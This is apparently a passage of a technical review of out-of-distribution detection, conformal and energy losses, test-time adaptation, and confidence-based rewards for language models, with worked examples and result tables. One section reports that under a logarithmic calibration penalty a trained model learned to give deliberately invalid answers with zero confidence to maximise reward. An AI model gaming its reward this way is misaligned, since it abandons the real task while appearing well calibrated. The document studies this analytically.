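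Einbinder and colleagues also simulated covariate shift by raising the share of erased test images from 20% to 100%. The conformal network's coverage stayed close to the 90% target, while that of the ordinary networks fell below it. The table's figures for erased images apply when every test image is erased. With full training, the conformal network has better coverage than the cross-entropy network (90% against 84%) but worse accuracy (35% against 43%). Conformal training therefore improved the network's uncertainty estimates for damaged images, but not its accuracy on them. The test is milder than a true shift because the network had seen erased images in training.

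The pattern was similar on records of credit card customers, of whom about 22% defaulted. With early stopping, the conformal loss raised coverage for defaulters from 42% to 52%, but it also raised the classification error from 24.36% to 28.52%. Einbinder and colleagues reply that error is a poor measure when the classes are so unequal, and indeed, predicting that nobody defaults would give an error of only about 22%. They report a better F-score, which balances missed defaulters against false alarms. The method is also slower to train, taking about 20 hours on 45,000 images, compared with 11 for cross-entropy.

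### Using calibration scores to place outliers

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS; Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) returns to training with outliers but uses calibration scores to set how strange they should be. Like VOS, GCOS creates outliers in the feature space of the network's next-to-last layer. Karzanov and Detyniecki object that VOS assumes each class's features form a Gaussian cloud, which may not be true of real features.

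After a warm-up period, each round of training begins with a pass over a held-out calibration set. For each class, the algorithm computes the Mahalanobis scores of the calibration features, written here as positive distances so that higher means more unusual, and records their 95th and 99th percentiles. During the round, it keeps a queue of recent training features and finds the directions in which they vary. The leading directions, which together explain 90% of the variance, describe how members of the class normally differ, so the algorithm uses the remaining low-variance directions to make outliers.

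The algorithm starts at the class mean μ and moves a distance α along a low-variance direction v to the point μ + αv. It uses binary search to find the distances at which the score equals each of the two percentiles, then picks α at random between them. Karzanov and Detyniecki call the points in this range a conformal shell.

Suppose two-dimensional features have variance 4 in one direction and 0.04 in the other, and the percentiles are 6.0 and 9.2. Along a single direction the score is α² divided by the variance, so the shell lies between 0.49 and 0.61 from the mean in the low-variance direction, whereas it would lie between 4.9 and 6.1 in the other. The outliers are therefore close to the class in Euclidean distance, but they differ from it in a way that its members rarely do.

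The loss compares these outliers with real features:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; S(z_{\text{in}})-S(z_{\text{out}})+m)\big]$$

S is a nonconformity score (energy in the main version), and the margin m is the gap between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the real scores in the batch. If m is 1, a real feature with an energy of −4.07 and an outlier at −1.79 incur no penalty, because they are more than 1 apart. With the outlier at −3.71, the penalty would be 0.64.

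The paper's equation and algorithm both give S without the minus sign that the energy needs. As printed, the loss would give the well-separated pair a penalty of 3.28, and training would push the two groups together and then past each other. The good detection results suggest a misprint, although one result discussed below leaves some doubt.

### What GCOS measured

Karzanov and Detyniecki focus on near-OOD detection, where the inputs to reject come from the same field as the training data. The table gives AUROC for an ordinary network, VOS, NCIS (which makes outliers with an image-generating diffusion model) and GCOS. Karzanov and Detyniecki report five GCOS runs separately, each with a different random seed, and the last column gives their average.

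| Known data | Inputs to reject | Ordinary | VOS | NCIS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Same digits, other colours | 85.60% | 94.71% | 96.72% | 99.50% | 92.90% |
| Ten dog breeds | Five other breeds | 88.35% | 99.25% | 99.35% | 99.55% | 97.39% |
| Intact industrial objects | Defective ones | 94.86% | 80.37% | 96.50% | 95.61% | 98.71% |
| Retinal images | Other eye diseases | 69.74% | 70.52% | 75.29% | 79.23% | 76.60% |
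| Average | | 84.64% | 86.21% | 91.97% | 93.47% | 91.40% |

GCOS beats NCIS in the main results, but its average over five runs is slightly below that of NCIS, so its lead is not secure. Its FPR95 varies even more, from 0% on the dog breeds in the main result to 24% over five runs. GCOS still has a clear average lead over VOS and the ordinary network, and it needs much less computation than diffusion methods. On a hundred ImageNet classes with less closely related outliers, GCOS and VOS were almost equal, with average AUROCs of 94.3% and 94.1%.

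None of these experiments reports classification accuracy on ordinary or shifted images. The closest figure comes from a separate object-detection test, where mean average precision on known objects was 48.8% with GCOS and 48.7% with the plain energy score. This suggests the extra loss did little harm to the main task.

Two of the four datasets treat images of known classes as outliers. One contains digits in unfamiliar colours, but a recoloured 3 is still a 3, and a robust classifier should label it correctly. In the main result, GCOS had an FPR95 of 1% on these digits, so it rejected 99% of them. The other dataset contains defective objects, which also keep their class, although a factory inspector would want the system to flag them. Good scores on such data therefore give no evidence of accuracy under distribution shift, and could come from a network that has become more sensitive to colour.

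GCOS also gives up the conformal guarantee during training. The calibration scores determine the outliers, and training on them changes the network that produces the next calibration scores. New inputs have not influenced the network in this way, so they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples. Karzanov and Detyniecki acknowledge this and describe the shell as a heuristic. They keep a second calibration set for after training, when the network no longer changes.

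With that second set they tried to detect outliers by p-value, which restores the guarantee for ordinary inputs, but the results were uneven. The best version reached an AUROC of 98.93% on the coloured digits, but the energy version reached only 2.40% on the dog breeds. They suggest that the small calibration sets made the p-values too coarse, but coarse p-values would pull the AUROC towards 50%. An AUROC of 2.40% means that the test almost always ranked the unknown breeds as more familiar than the known ones, which a reversed sign would explain better.

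### Training the energy as a density

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, train on a detection score without a calibration set or a collection of outliers. They use the energy E(x) to define how probable the network considers an image to be, with p(x) proportional to e^(−E(x)). Their method, the joint energy-based model (JEM), maximises

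$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y\mid x) + \log p(x)$$

Maximising the first term is ordinary classification training. Maximising the second trains the network to give real images a high probability. The same logits can be used for both terms, because the energy can change while the class probabilities stay the same.

Probabilities must add up to 1 over all possible images, so the network can raise p(x) for real images only by lowering it elsewhere. Nobody can compute that total directly, so the trainer draws samples from the model. The sampler repeatedly alters an image's pixels to lower its energy, adding a little noise each time. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that about 20 steps per update is usual. The optimiser then lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the samples. The samples act as outliers that the network generates itself, drawn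 from where it assigns too much probability. The two adjustments cancel once the samples resemble real data.

This reduced accuracy somewhat. JEM reached 92.9% on CIFAR-10, against 95.8% for a standard network of the same family. Most of that gap came from removing batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, since the standard network reached only 93.6% without it. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 72.2% with JEM and 74.2% for the same architecture without JEM. On house numbers, the two were nearly equal, at 96.7% and 96.6%.

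In return, calibration improved greatly. The ordinary CIFAR-100 network was highly overconfident, while Grathwohl and colleagues describe theirs as nearly perfectly calibrated. They argue that a less accurate classifier can be more useful if users can tell from its confidence when to ask a human.

Detection results were mixed. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and the top softmax probability as the score, JEM had a lower AUROC than the ordinary network on house numbers (0.89 against 0.93) but a higher one on photographs of faces (0.79 against 0.62). Using the density that JEM was trained to model as the score gave lower AUROCs than JEM's softmax score on both, at 0.67 for house numbers and 0.75 for faces.

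Grathwohl and colleagues also report better adversarial robustness. They had reason to expect it, because an attacker and the sampler both change an image by following the network's gradients, and training then reduces the effect of those changes. This argument does not extend to snow and fog, because they do not follow the gradients.

The method is also hard to train. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes that the method's inventors considered instability its most significant flaw. According to *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022), the user has to restart with twice as many sampling steps when training diverges. Later versions are faster and more stable.

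### A score that nobody has yet fed back

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to stating the full claim. Its score, MACS, estimates the likely classes from the activations at each of many layers in a trained network, then compares the resulting map with the typical map for the predicted class. A low score means the network reached its answer in an unusual way. The last sentence of the conclusions proposes integrating MACS into "training-time feedback loops to enhance calibration and robustness" as future work, but the paper does not test this.

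Putting conformity scores into the training loss would require deciding what a low score should lead to. Capelli and colleagues count corrupted CIFAR-100 images as inputs to detect, and MACS separates them more easily as the corruption gets stronger. Training the network to be less confident when scores are low could therefore teach it to reject blurred images of known classes.

Existing experiments with conformal and energy losses support the claim that these losses improve reliability. They found smaller prediction sets, steadier coverage, better calibration and some gains in detection. Once early stopping removes the losses' advantage against overfitting, they either leave ID accuracy unchanged or slightly reduce it. Only the test on erased images directly measured accuracy under distribution shift, and the conformal loss did not improve it.

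## The case for letting uncertainty guide retraining, adaptation and rewards

An uncertainty score can guide data selection, adaptation after deployment and rewards even when it isn't part of the training loss. In data selection, a person supplies the right answer for each chosen input. If training relies on the network's own confidence instead, it might only make the network surer of its mistakes.

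### Retraining on surprising inputs

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, record the activations that each training example produces in a network. They then measure how far the activations of a new input depart from these, and call the result its surprise. A likelihood-based version estimates the density of the training activations and takes its negative logarithm, so rare activations score high. A distance-based version uses a ratio:

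$$\mathrm{DSA}(x)=\frac{\lVert a(x)-a(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert a(x_a)-a(x_b)\rVert}$$

Here a(x) is the list of activations for input x, x_a is the nearest training example in the class the network predicts for x, and x_b is the nearest example to x_a from any other class. If an image of a car in snow is 6 units from the nearest training image of a car, and that training image is 4 units from the nearest image of a truck, the score is 1.5. An image of a car in sunshine, 2 units from the same training image, would score 0.5.

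To test whether surprise can guide retraining, Kim and colleagues attacked trained networks with adversarial images. They drew 100 of these images at random from a chosen range of surprise, trained the networks on them with correct labels for five more epochs, and measured accuracy on all the images from the same attack. The ranges widened from the lowest quarter of the scale to the full scale. The table gives averages over 20 runs for the FGSM and C&W attacks.

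| Data and attack | Surprise score | Before retraining | Lowest quarter | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, FGSM | Distance | 11.65% | 15.60% | 27.69% |
| Digits, C&W | Likelihood | 8.92% | 92.51% | 92.56% |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | Likelihood | 0.31% | 34.38% | 45.74% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | Distance | 6.13% | 14.86% | 13.12% |

The improvement of "up to 77.5%" reported in the abstract is the relative increase from 15.60% to 27.69% in the first row, a gain of about 12 percentage points. In the second row, the range made almost no difference, because 100 labelled images raised accuracy from 9% to over 92% either way. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons.

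These results show that leaving out the more surprising images often lowers accuracy. They don't show that surprising inputs make better training data than random ones, because drawing from the full range is close to drawing at random. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) likewise describes surprise adequacy as intended to achieve diversity of surprise.

One result is also hard to reconcile with the others. On digits under C&W, the full range reached only 13.61% in the distance-based experiment but 92.56% in the likelihood-based one. Unless the upper limit of one scale excluded many images, both experiments drew images at random from the same set, so the choice of score can't explain the 79-point gap.

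### The value of the labels and the value of the score

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, used a random baseline to separate the two and repeated every experiment with 100 separately trained networks. They divided the test data in two, chose inputs to label from one part and measured accuracy on the other. The table covers their test sets with corrupted inputs. The last two columns show how many points each score added beyond random selection.

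| Data | Before retraining | Random selection | Added by distance-based surprise | Added by softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.68% | 95.52% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Clothing | 72.17% | 75.20% | 1.41 | 1.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.74% | 65.66% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Film reviews | 80.28% | 81.45% | 0.48 | 0.38 |

On the clothing images, labeling randomly chosen inputs added 3.03 points, and choosing the inputs by their surprise score instead added another 1.41. On all four datasets, choosing by surprise added a little under half as much as labeling random inputs did. This is direct evidence of a gain in accuracy on shifted data, and the test sets probably understate it because they mix ordinary inputs with corrupted ones. When the test data had no corruptions, neither score added more than 0.3 points.

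The gain does not depend on comparing inputs with the training data. Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference in performance between softmax confidence, the simplest score available, and distance-based surprise, which makes that comparison. Ranking a set of digits took about a second with softmax confidence and over 17 minutes with distance-based surprise.

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who wrote *The Best of Both Worlds*), reports a less favourable result. The study compared 15 ways of choosing between 50 and 200 inputs to label, in 30 settings covering images, text and Android apps. Distance-based surprise was by far the best at finding mistakes. In the 22 classification settings, the network had misclassified about 105 of the 125 inputs this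 method chose in an average batch. Yet retraining on these batches lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average, while a method that seeks varied neuron activations raised it by 4.37. Over all 30 settings, likelihood-based surprise gained 4.46 points, less than half a point more than the 4.04 gained by random selection.

Distance-based surprise has a poor average largely because of the Android apps. The original data came from 2017. On test sets that included apps from 2018 and 2019, accuracy fell by 23.26 and 27.90 points with distance-based surprise, but rose by 0.57 and 0.76 points with random selection. For this kind of data, Zhang and colleagues recommend retraining on the selected apps alone. The network had previously got almost all the apps selected using surprise wrong, so retraining may have overwritten what it got right.

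Their measure of improvement also penalizes methods that are good at finding errors. They remove the selected inputs from the test set and compare accuracy on the rest before and after retraining. One digit classifier had an accuracy of 98.68%, or 132 errors on 10,000 images. Distance-based surprise picked out about 60 of those errors on average, leaving only 72 to correct, so the largest possible gain fell from about 1.3 percentage points to 0.7. The actual gain was 0.42 points, against 0.96 for random selection. The penalty explains much of that gap but not all of it, since random selection also achieved a larger share of its possible gain. Weiss and Tonella avoid the problem by setting the evaluation data aside before selecting inputs.

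Results were mixed when the shifted data came from a different collection rather than artificial corruption. On Android malware, selecting by likelihood-based surprise gained 10.16 points, compared with 8.81 for random selection and 7.42 for distance-based surprise. On handwritten characters, random selection gained the most, at 5.97 points, followed by likelihood-based surprise at 5.69 and distance-based surprise at 5.04.

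Selection can still be useful when labels are expensive. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020) describes a trial with road images from Hyundai, in which people have to label every pixel. Skipping the least surprising images saved 30 to 50% of the labelling cost, with negligible effect on evaluation accuracy. This makes testing a network cheaper rather than making the network more robust, but the paper also reports that surprise helps to choose images for retraining.

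Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a very surprising input may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. During data selection, the person who labels the image can discard it or add a new class, but no one checks inputs this way when a model adapts after deployment.

### Adapting to unlabelled inputs

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, update a network using only the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. Their method, also called Tent, minimises the entropy of the predictions:

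$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\log p_k(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Wang and colleagues chose it because predictions with lower entropy are more often correct on corrupted images.

Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. For each batch, it replaces the mean μ and standard deviation σ stored from training with those of the new inputs. Each layer then rescales its features z to γ(z − μ)/σ + β, and the optimiser adjusts γ and β to reduce entropy:

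$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta}$$

Here η is the step size. (The paper's diagram has plus signs, which would raise the entropy.) These parameters make up less than 1% of the network. When Wang and colleagues updated all the weights instead, the network never performed better than it did without adaptation.

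Test-time energy adaptation (TEA) lowers the energy of the new inputs instead of their entropy. Both objectives reduce uncertainty, whereas outlier exposure increases it. The table shows one step of size 1 taken directly on an input's logits, starting from (1, 0.5, 0.5).

| Step | New logits | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.45 |
| Outlier exposure | (0.88, 0.56, 0.56) | 0.41 |
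| Lower entropy | (1.12, 0.44, 0.44) | 0.50 |
| Lower energy | (1.45, 0.77, 0.77) | 0.50 |

Lowering the energy raises all three logits, with the largest rising most. An adaptation method can also raise the energy of samples the model generates, as Grathwohl and colleagues did with JEM.

The predicted class stays the same in every row, so sharpening a single prediction cannot correct it. Accuracy can improve only because all inputs share γ and β. If making the clear cases more certain moves the features in a way that also suits the unclear ones, some wrong predictions will change. Tent has no labels to learn from, so the extra information comes from how the new inputs are distributed.

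Wang and colleagues separated the effect of the new means and standard deviations from the effect of minimising entropy. The table gives error rates, so lower is better. The corrupted images have the most severe level of damage.

| Test data | No adaptation | New means and deviations | With entropy minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
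| House numbers to handwritten digits | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |

On CIFAR-10, 23.5 of the 26.5 points of improvement came from the new means and deviations, which use no uncertainty score. Entropy minimisation added the other 3.0. Its share was larger on the digits, where a network trained on house numbers had to recognise handwriting. These are real gains in accuracy on shifted data, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 Tent also beat methods that had access to the original training data.

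In the opposite direction, from handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent increased the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. The network was already wrong on most of these images, so Tent made it more confident in many mistakes. A fall in entropy is a poor guide to how much the classifier has improved, even on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where Tent usually helps. Across the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in classification loss was only 0.22.

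Tent also failed to help on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, two test sets made by repeating the original datasets' collection procedures. The shift in these is natural, with no obvious cause such as blur or noise. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) tests methods that learn from unlabelled data on eight datasets with realistic shifts. It also reports limited success, including for self-training, in which a network learns from its own predictions.

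Mistakes can also build up, because each update changes the network that makes the next predictions. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns of this. It also reports that the developers of EATA, an adaptation method, found that adapting on high-entropy inputs can hurt performance. EATA therefore updates only on inputs whose entropy is below a threshold, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains. This filter should prevent many bad updates, but it lets confident mistakes through. It also excludes the most uncertain shifted inputs, whose predictions may most need correcting.

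### Unknown classes among the new inputs

If deer appear among the cars, raising confidence on the deer damages detection. The deer can also reduce accuracy on the cars through the normalisation layers. Suppose a feature averages 0 for cars in snow and 4 for deer. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 2, so normalisation shifts the cars away from the values the later layers were trained on.

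Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, report that many leading adaptation methods do poorly when the new data include unknown classes. They blame inaccurate estimates of both the data distribution and the model's confidence. Their method, UniEnt, first sorts the unlabelled inputs into those that probably belong to known classes and those that probably don't. It then lowers entropy on the first group and raises it on the second. With λ as a weight, the objective in outline is

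$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{presumed known}}\big[H(x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{presumed unknown}}\big[H(x)\big]$$

The second term has the same aim as outlier exposure, but it uses unconfirmed outliers from deployment. Wild-data training also learns from unlabelled mixtures of this kind.

This resolves the conflict over whether to raise or lower uncertainty, but only if the sorting is right. The network would become less confident about a snowy car placed in the second group and more confident about a deer placed in the first. If 100 shifted cars and 100 deer arrive and 80% of each are sorted correctly, the network becomes less certain about 20 cars and more certain about 20 deer. In such a system the detection score also guides training, so its errors determine which inputs the network learns to misjudge.

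### Confidence as a reward for language models

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a language model writes several answers to a question and receives a reward for each. Training makes the higher-rewarded answers more likely. The reward usually comes from an outside check, such as comparison with a known solution. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, a method that replaces this check with a measure of the model's confidence called self-certainty. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the words or parts of words from which the model builds its answer, the measure at each position is

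$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p) = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_j\big)$$

where U is the uniform distribution and p_j is the probability the model gives to token j. With only three tokens, probabilities of (0.94, 0.05, 0.01) give a self-certainty of 1.46, and (0.48, 0.45, 0.07) give 0.30. Apart from a constant, this is the penalty in outlier exposure. Outlier exposure minimises it on outliers, while Intuitor maximises it on the model's own answers.

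Intuitor uses the rewards within an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group. In the standard form, an answer with reward u_i has an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{u_i-\operatorname{mean}(u)}{\operatorname{std}(u)}$$

and training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages. Suppose four answers have self-certainties of 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and only the last is correct. Their advantages are 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −1.6, so training makes the correct answer less likely. A reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others would give it an advantage of 1.7.

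Intuitor has no outside source of right answers, so it can raise accuracy only on questions where the model's more confident answers are already more often correct. On those questions, training can make the model reliably produce good answers that it previously produced only some of the time, which would be useful even though it adds no new facts. Outside the training domain, the gain would last only if confidence still tracked correctness, and that condition did not hold for Tent on house numbers.

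Training could improve accuracy but worsen calibration. For example, if training raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 65% and its average confidence from 0.6 to 0.9, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0 to 0.25.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) keeps the outside check and also asks the model to state its confidence. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. The method, RLCR, rewards correctness and subtracts a Brier penalty:

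$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

A confident wrong answer receives the lowest possible reward, −1, so this signal can correct a mistake that Intuitor would reinforce. If an answer has probability p of being correct, stating a confidence of p gives the highest expected reward, p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that answer's probability of being correct as its confidence.

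The choice of penalty matters a great deal. A logarithmic penalty also encourages honest confidence, but the expected reward becomes

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

For an answer with a 34.4% chance of being correct, this expected reward is −0.30. A model can do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it, which earns 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.12, so it remains the better choice.

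The same thing happened in training. On a toy task of predicting the next option, or "arm", the model with the logarithmic penalty learned to name an invalid arm with zero confidence almost every time.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 34.4% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Logarithmic | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model that never gave a right answer was perfectly calibrated. The version with the Brier penalty was well calibrated and still made real attempts, but its confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, possibly because the toy task offered few clues for telling them apart. Its Brier score was 0.22, almost the same as the 0.226 that a model would get by being right 34.4% of the time and stating 34.4% confidence in every answer.

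## The case that detection training lowers accuracy under shift

The first papers on outlier exposure and energy losses did not report accuracy on shifted images. Zhang and colleagues measured it in *The Best of Both Worlds* and found that detection training often lowers it, sometimes by more than ten points. They attribute the drop to the similar features a network can produce for unknown-class images and shifted images of known classes. If a deer and a car in snow produce similar features, training the network to be uncertain about the deer will probably make it less certain about the car.

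Studies of detectors give this premise some support. *The Effect of Covariate Shift and Network Training on Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mariani, Klomp and colleagues, 2023) found that detection depends heavily on covariate shift and much less on semantic shift. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, 2024) found that most detectors improve as the semantic shift grows, but that some also tend to flag images with an extreme covariate shift. These results concern the scores that networks produce, so they don't establish whether training on outliers makes a network misclassify images with covariate shift.

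### A lower bound on the loss

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies to outlier exposure, which they call entropy regularisation. For a network f with K classes, it states that

$$\mathrm{GError}_{\text{cov}}(f)\;\ge\; C-\sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{unknown}}\Big[\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f)-\log K}\Big]-2\,d_{\mathcal F}$$

The left side is the average cross-entropy loss on covariate-shifted images. L_reg is the outlier exposure penalty, measured on the test images from unknown classes. It reaches its minimum, log K, when the predictions are perfectly even, so the square root measures how far they are from even.

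The term d_F measures how different shifted images are from unknown-class images for networks of a given type. For each kind of image, the difference between two networks' predicted probabilities is scored from 0 to 1. d_F is the largest value, over all pairs of such networks, of the score on shifted images minus the score on unknown-class images. If d_F is small, two networks whose predictions match on deer must also have nearly matching predictions on snowy cars.

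C does not depend on how the network was trained. The proof implies that, when every image has one unambiguous label, C is at most 1 − 2/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, this limit is 0.8.

The proof has three steps. A low penalty means that predictions on unknown-class images are spread nearly evenly across the classes. If d_F is small, predictions on shifted images must be nearly even too. Nearly even predictions are far from the true labels, so the cross-entropy on shifted images cannot be close to zero.

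An outlier with logits (4, 1, 0) in a three-class problem has a penalty of 2.40. The minimum is 1.10, so the middle term is 1.61. C is at most 0.33, so the bound is negative, which makes it uninformative because cross-entropy is never below zero. If training made the network assign equal probability to every class on all unknown-class images, the middle term would be zero and the bound could rise to 0.33.

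Cross-entropy can rise without the network making more mistakes. Suppose a network gives a snowy car probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), with the correct class first, and detection training softens them to (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.92, but the answer is still "car". With ten classes, a network could give the correct class 0.44 every time and split the rest evenly. Its loss would be 0.82, which is higher than the bound can require, but its accuracy would be 100%, so the theorem does not imply any wrong answers.

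Softer predictions may still be more fragile. In the example, the gap between the top two logits shrinks from 2.89 to 0.29, so a much smaller disturbance could change the answer. This matters only if snow still moves the logits as much as before. If training shrank all the differences between logits in proportion, snow would also change those differences less.

The bound also weakens as the two kinds of image become easier to separate. With ten classes, it falls to zero or below once d_F reaches 0.4. If one network labelled snowy cars "car" and deer "truck", while another labelled everything "truck", they would agree about the deer and disagree about the cars, which would put d_F close to 1. So the theorem is informative only if no network of that type can separate the two groups well, but a good detector has to separate them.

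Zhang and colleagues reply that a limited d_F is realistic because unknown-class images are extremely diverse and some closely resemble known classes, as in the lookalike pairs they show from large benchmarks. But d_F is based on averages over all the images, so a few lookalikes would not make it small.

### Why energy losses might have the same effect

The energy-margin loss does not ask for even predictions, so Zhang and colleagues use a separate argument for it. For an outlier whose energy is below the margin, the gradient of the penalty is

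$$2\,\big(m_{\text{out}}-E(\tilde x)\big)\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(\tilde x)\,\nabla_\theta f_k(\tilde x)$$

The factor p_k makes training lower the largest logit the most, which brings the logits closer together. Zhang and colleagues infer that an energy-trained network also tends towards uniform predictions on outliers and faces the same conflict.

For example, suppose a single outlier has logits (4, 1, 0) and the margin is the illustrative −2. If small steps act directly on the logits until the penalty reaches zero, the logits end at about (1.56, 0.58, −0.18). The top probability falls from 0.94 to 0.64, so the distribution is flatter but still far from even. The argument points to a tendency, but the strength of that tendency has to be measured.

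### Accuracy on noisy images

For the CIFAR experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a large network on ordinary images, then either fine-tuned it with outliers or, for some methods, trained a new network with outliers from the start. They measured accuracy under shift by adding Gaussian noise to the test images. The outliers came from either ImageNet-RC, which contains shrunken images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, or TIN-597, a more recent alternative.

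The table shows CIFAR-10 results averaged over five runs. DPN trains the network to predict a distribution over possible class probabilities and makes that distribution flat for outliers. POEM selects outliers close to the boundary of the known classes.

| Training | Outliers | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 96.11% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| Entropy regularisation | ImageNet-RC | 96.04% | 72.57% | 6.63% |
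| Entropy regularisation | TIN-597 | 95.94% | 80.51% | 11.60% |
| Energy margins | ImageNet-RC | 96.10% | 79.03% | 3.61% |
| Energy margins | TIN-597 | 95.38% | 83.67% | 19.36% |
| DPN | ImageNet-RC | 95.69% | 85.52% | 4.28% |
| DPN | TIN-597 | 94.39% | 79.23% | 17.27% |
| POEM | ImageNet-RC | 94.32% | 78.89% | 3.32% |
| POEM | TIN-597 | 95.44% | 83.17% | 24.34% |

Entropy regularisation with ImageNet-RC lowered accuracy by almost 15 points on noisy images but hardly at all on ordinary ones. The drop on noisy images is much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 3.87 points for that method and 0.58 for plain training.

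Good detection alone does not explain the loss of accuracy. DPN with ImageNet-RC had an FPR95 of 4.28% and lost less than two points on noisy images. With TIN-597, it detected less well and lost eight points. WOODS, the earlier method that learns from unlabelled deployment data, lost seven points with ImageNet-RC, although Zhang and colleagues ran it here without any shifted images in that data.

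On CIFAR-100, entropy regularisation lowered noisy accuracy from 55.95% to 45.48% with ImageNet-RC as the outlier set and to 46.25% with TIN-597. The choice of outliers made a difference of less than one point, compared with eight points on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet-200, with 200 ImageNet classes as the known data and the other 800 as outliers, there was almost no loss in accuracy from entropy regularisation. It scored 74.75% against 74.84% for plain training, a gap well within the variation between runs. It also improved detection only slightly, lowering FPR95 from 58.23% to 53.62%. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the energy score, the plain network reached 51.94% without retraining. Energy training lost 1.5 points of noisy accuracy on this dataset and had a worse FPR95 (59.73%) than the plain network.

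Zhang and colleagues measured the entropy of predictions on covariate-shifted images before and after energy training, which offers a way to test the proposed mechanism.

| Known classes | Outliers | Entropy before | Entropy after | Loss of noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 0.11 | 1.05 | 8.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 3.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 0.92 | 3.39 | 7.8 points |
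| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 6.0 points |

Entropy rose in every case, as predicted, but spreading uncertainty can't be the whole explanation for the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, entropy rose about thirty times as much with ImageNet-RC as with TIN-597, while accuracy fell only about twice as much. With TIN-597, the network lost nearly four points of accuracy while staying almost as confident as before.

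### Reducing the weight of the penalty

Defenders of detection training can object that these were default settings. Zhang and colleagues used weights of 0.5 for entropy regularisation and 0.1 for energy margins, following the original implementations. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen their weights to protect ordinary accuracy, which does not protect accuracy on noisy images.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC, Zhang and colleagues also varied the weights. The table gives the error on noisy images, so lower is better.

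| Entropy weight | Error | FPR95 | Energy weight | Error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.55% | 35.15% | 0 | 9.55% | 20.57% |
| 0.0005 | 13.58% | 8.36% | 0.0001 | 9.46% | 14.69% |
| 0.005 | 15.48% | 6.37% | 0.001 | 10.32% | 13.54% |
| 0.05 | 17.97% | 5.71% | 0.01 | 16.43% | 8.15% |
| 0.5 | 18.53% | 5.60% | 0.1 | 24.38% | 6.11% |

Zhang and colleagues take this to confirm the conflict, since a stronger penalty improves detection and raises the error almost every time. The results also support the objection about tuning. With entropy regularisation, the smallest weight achieved about nine tenths of the total improvement in FPR95. Increasing that weight a thousandfold raised the error by five points and lowered FPR95 by less than three more. With energy margins, the smallest weight lowered FPR95 by nearly six points without lowering accuracy.

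Tuning has limits, though. Even the smallest entropy weight lowered accuracy by four points. Energy training reached an FPR95 below 10% only with an error of at least 16.43%. Tuning the energy weight on noisy images could improve detection without lowering accuracy, but the detector would still let through about one in seven unknown-class images.

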